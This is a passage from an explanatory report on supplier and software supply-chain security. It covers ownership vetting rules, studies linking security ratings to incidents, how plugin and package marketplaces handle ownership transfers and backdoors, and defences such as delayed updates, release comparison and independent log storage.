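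Companies that do classified work face much stricter rules. They must disclose foreign interests, starting at 5% of the shares, and report any change of ownership or control, even if the new owner is American. Their senior manager must be an American citizen with a security clearance, so an AI agent could advise that manager but not take the job. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to extend checks on foreign ownership to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, with an exception for commercial products and services. The Pentagon issued an internal instruction on this in 2024, but contractors are bound only by the terms in their contracts.

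EU data protection law is perhaps the most likely to reveal an AI agent. A supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to pass that data to another company, and must tell the customer about any new company in time for the customer to object. If the MSP's agent ran on an outside developer's servers and read patient records there, the MSP would normally have to name that developer to the hospital. If the MSP ran a downloaded model on its own machines, no other company would receive the data, so this duty would not apply.

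The main voluntary standard is Special Publication 800-161 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), revised in 2022. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but any organisation can use it. It recommends ranking suppliers by how much harm they could cause, putting security duties in contracts and continuing to monitor suppliers after signing. Its supplier assessments also cover foreign ownership, control or influence. A hospital that followed it would probably ask who owned the MSP and ask again later. But the hospital would choose how often to ask, and a domestic buyer of the MSP might not raise concern.

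### Does vetting predict breaches?

Several studies have compared the answers and ratings used in vetting with later security incidents. The results suggest that both are informative about the risk of incidents, but none of the studies tested whether vetting can identify a hostile owner.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched insurance claims with companies' answers to hundreds of questions about their own security. Automatically applying secure settings to servers and other systems stood out among the measures. Companies that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than companies that did not (Marsh McLennan, 2023). In later research, Marsh McLennan found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were only 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

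These are correlations, and companies that automate their settings may be more careful in other ways too. Answers given to an insurer may also be more reliable than those in an ordinary supplier questionnaire. An insurer can contest a claim if the policyholder gave false answers, whereas a supplier that wants a contract has a reason to overstate its security.

Security ratings avoid this problem because the ratings company scans for weaknesses visible from the internet, such as outdated software, instead of relying on the supplier's answers. *Risky Business* (2019) showed that such measurements were statistically related to infections by botnets, networks of computers that criminals control remotely.

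In a larger study, published by Bitsight, Marsh McLennan compared the Bitsight rating of each of 12,000 organisations at the start of a year with its incidents during that year, from 2018 to 2021. Companies with worse ratings tended to have more incidents. But incidents occurred at a rate of only 2.35% a year, which limits how well a rating can predict whether any one supplier will have one. Even if badly rated companies had incidents at three times that rate, about 93% of them would get through the year without one.

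A supplier with a hostile owner might have an excellent security rating. Someone who bought an MSP to read its customers' files would want to keep other intruders out, and so would have good reason to install security fixes promptly. Ratings could still help in the dental software firm's case, where the owner meant no harm, because the backup service's rating might drop if the new owner cut staff and maintenance fell behind.

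Vetting also burdens honest suppliers. Participants in *No Silver Bullet* described expensive audits and long questionnaires from different customers that asked similar but not identical questions. Adding one standard question about changes of ownership would take a supplier a few minutes. A full investigation of every owner would take much longer and would probably favour large suppliers, which can employ people to answer the questions.

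### Marketplaces without contracts

Most people who install a free plugin have no contract with its owner and never vet them. They depend on the marketplace that distributes the plugin. Before the Essential Plugin attack, WordPress.org checked that a plugin's owner wanted to transfer it. *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner*, a page of its developer handbook, lets owners of plugins with fewer than 10,000 users make the transfer themselves. Owners of larger plugins had to email the staff from their own address, explain the reason for the transfer and name the new owner's account.

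This check protects an owner from someone who tries to steal a plugin, but the sellers of Essential Plugin wanted to sell. Taylor (2026), in *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker*, argued that telling users about the new owner and reviewing the new owner's first code change would have caught the attack. About five years earlier, ianatkins, in *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*, had asked WordPress.org to tell users when a plugin changed hands, pointing out that a new owner might change how the plugin shares data.

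WordPress.org has since concentrated on the code. *Protect The Shire* (2026), its 5 June announcement, mentioned the Essential Plugin sale and introduced a hold of up to 24 hours on new releases. Developers had made more than 3,000 changes to plugins the day before, far more than WordPress.org's reviewers could read. *Update on the status of the team* (2026) reports that the reviewers were already handling about 700 new plugins a week in May.

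At first, the AI review that runs during the hold could only alert people. When it detected a backdoor on 28 July, people still had to close the plugin, which they did 26 minutes after the security firm Wordfence contacted them. Under the system that *Automated security review for plugin releases* announced on 9 September, a high risk score blocks a release automatically. That system would have given WordPress.org a good chance of stopping Essential Plugin's backdoor, which let an outside server run commands.

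According to *Automated Security Review*, another handbook page, the review's block applies to one version and leaves the plugin in the directory, and the developer receives the findings. This is fair to honest developers, who are sometimes blocked by mistake, but it also shows dishonest ones what the review found. A repeated attempt to release similar code should lead a person to look at the account. None of the changes WordPress.org has announced since April appears to involve vetting buyers or telling users about a sale.

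Other marketplaces have similar gaps. On npm, the JavaScript registry, an owner transfers a package by inviting a new maintainer and then removing their own name. npm's *Transferring a package from a user account to another user account* describes no review of the newcomer and no notice to users. npm has put more effort into stopping thieves. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced an optional system in which a maintainer must approve each release with a second login step. That helps if someone steals an automated publishing key, but a hostile new owner would approve the release themselves.

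PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, had a different problem with transfers. An audit found that when one organisation transferred a project to another, members of the old organisation's team could keep full access that the new owner couldn't see. PyPI fixed the fault and found that it hadn't affected any past transfers (PyPI, 2026). In July, PyPI also stopped developers from adding files to releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A new owner therefore can't add harmful files to an old version that people already trust, but can still publish a new version.

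Browser-extension stores review code, but users usually have to discover a sale for themselves. According to the technology site Chipp.in, no browser announces changes of ownership, but an add-on called Under New Management regularly checks whether an extension's developer details in the Chrome Web Store have changed and shows a red badge if they have. Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* requires developers to tell users if they change how they handle data, but a hostile buyer would be unlikely to comply.

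Google's reviews have also missed extensions that resembled ones it had already banned. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, collected 366,617 Chrome extensions over four years and looked for ones that behaved alike. They found 17,021 suspect extensions still in the store. Of the extensions that broke the rules, 86% were extremely similar to earlier ones that Google had removed, and removal took months or even years. The data ends in March 2024, so it doesn't show how well the store works now. A surge in submissions has since lengthened review times, according to Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*.

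Requiring notice of every sale would take little effort, and honest sellers would mostly comply. Zach Edwards of the security firm Silent Push told ReversingLabs that sellers currently face no real penalty for not disclosing a sale, and that both legitimate companies and attackers are trying to buy code with many users. Users might soon ignore the notices, though, if nearly all the sales were harmless. Notices would be more useful to web hosting companies, which could examine the next release once on behalf of thousands of customers.

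### Defences that do not depend on the owner

A customer can also limit what its suppliers can do, whoever owns them. These limits guard against thieves, careless staff and AI agents as well as hostile buyers.

The hospital could give its managed service provider administrator rights only when there is work to do, and have them expire afterwards. If the work takes four hours a week, the provider would lack those rights about 98% of the time. Someone at the hospital would have to approve each request, including urgent ones at night. The approver also can't easily tell whether a session has a second purpose, so a hostile owner could copy the records during the next routine repair.

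Limiting what the supplier can read is therefore better protection than limiting when it can log in. A backup company can store patient files without being able to read them if the hospital encrypts them first and keeps the key. But the supplier then can't search the backup or restore a single record as easily, and if the hospital loses the key, it loses the backup too. A managed service provider that repairs the hospital's database will usually need broader access.

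**Delayed updates.** Customers can wait a few days before installing a new release, hoping someone else finds any harmful code first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that several tools for installing software packages added this option in 2025 and 2026. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reports that npm added its version in February.

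Delaying updates works well when people discover an attack quickly. In April 2026 attackers took over the update servers of Smart Slider 3 Pro, a WordPress plugin, and about six hours passed before anyone detected the malicious version, according to The Next Web. A one-day delay would have protected a website from that attack, but not from Essential Plugin's backdoor, which lay unused for eight months. Even a week's delay would have been too short for Display Widgets or event-stream. Buyers who hide malicious code well can outlast any delay a customer would tolerate, unless somebody examines the code in the meantime.

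The hold also delays security fixes. Rafaela (2026), in *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*, measured the WordPress.org hold over 17 days in July. The hold delayed 81 releases that fixed publicly known flaws in 79 plugins, which had a combined 9.9 million or so installations. The typical delay was 24.4 hours until 16 July and about 6.8 hours after that, and security fixes waited as long as any other release. Rafaela, who works for Patchstack, a company that sells protection against such flaws, found no attacks that exploited them during the hold. But Patchstack puts the median time before mass attacks on the most heavily exploited flaws at five hours, so even the shorter delay carries some risk.

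Rafaela suggests letting confirmed security fixes through faster. That seems reasonable if someone other than the developer confirms the fix. Otherwise, a hostile owner could label a backdoor a security fix, much as Essential Plugin's buyer labelled one a compatibility check.

Many customers already install fixes so slowly that a few more days would make little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects written in Java and related languages that used Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates. Projects that had it propose only security fixes took a median of 73.2 days to adopt a fixed release, compared with 10.4 days for those that had it propose all new versions. A three-day wait would add about 4% to the first delay and 29% to the second, so it would affect customers who update promptly the most. *YUL* (2026)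 also warns that such waits lengthen the time a project runs on an outdated version.

**Review after a change of owner.** InfoQ advises developers to examine closely the first release after any transfer. For a marketplace, this would take much less work than having people read every release. If 600 WordPress plugins changed hands each year, reviewers would have about 12 transfers a week to check, compared with some 700 new plugins. Such a review might have stopped both the Essential Plugin and Display Widgets attacks.

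A patient buyer could publish a harmless release first, which is a reason to continue the extra review for perhaps a year. The longer review would also delay fixes from honest new owners. The review depends on the marketplace knowing about the sale, and a seller who hands over a password instead of transferring the plugin leaves no record of the sale.

A customer or marketplace can compare each release with the one before and examine only what changed. An afternoon would have been enough for a reviewer to read the lines that Essential Plugin's buyer added. The reviewer doesn't need any information about the owner, and AI models have made the comparison much less work. Comparing versions is harder for commercial software whose source code is secret, because the customer has only the finished program. A large customer could negotiate the right to have an independent expert inspect the code,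 but a small one such as a dental practice could not.

Comparison also misses code that arrives after installation, such as polyfill.io's scripts. A website can tell browsers to reject a script that differs from an approved copy, but polyfill.io sent different code to different browsers, which made that impractical. Keeping a copy on the website's own server would have worked, but the copy would have needed updating by hand. npm version 12 reduces a related risk by no longer running packages' installation scripts by default, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Some packages need those scripts, so developers have to approve them individually.

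Many managed service providers (MSPs) run their customers' security logs along with the rest of their IT, so an MSP's owner who copied patient records could also delete the evidence. A hospital could guard against this by sending a second copy of the logs to a separate company, in storage that nobody can edit for a fixed period. The logs would show if the MSP's account suddenly read every patient file. They would also show if one technician's account was active all night for a week, which might be the hospital's first sign that software was doing the work.

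Somebody has to read those logs and know what the MSP was supposed to be doing. The customer therefore has to pay for storage and for an analyst who does not work for the MSP. A hospital can probably afford this, but a small dental practice may not be able to. The logs can also contain personal information about patients and staff, so the company that stores them becomes another supplier for the hospital to vet.
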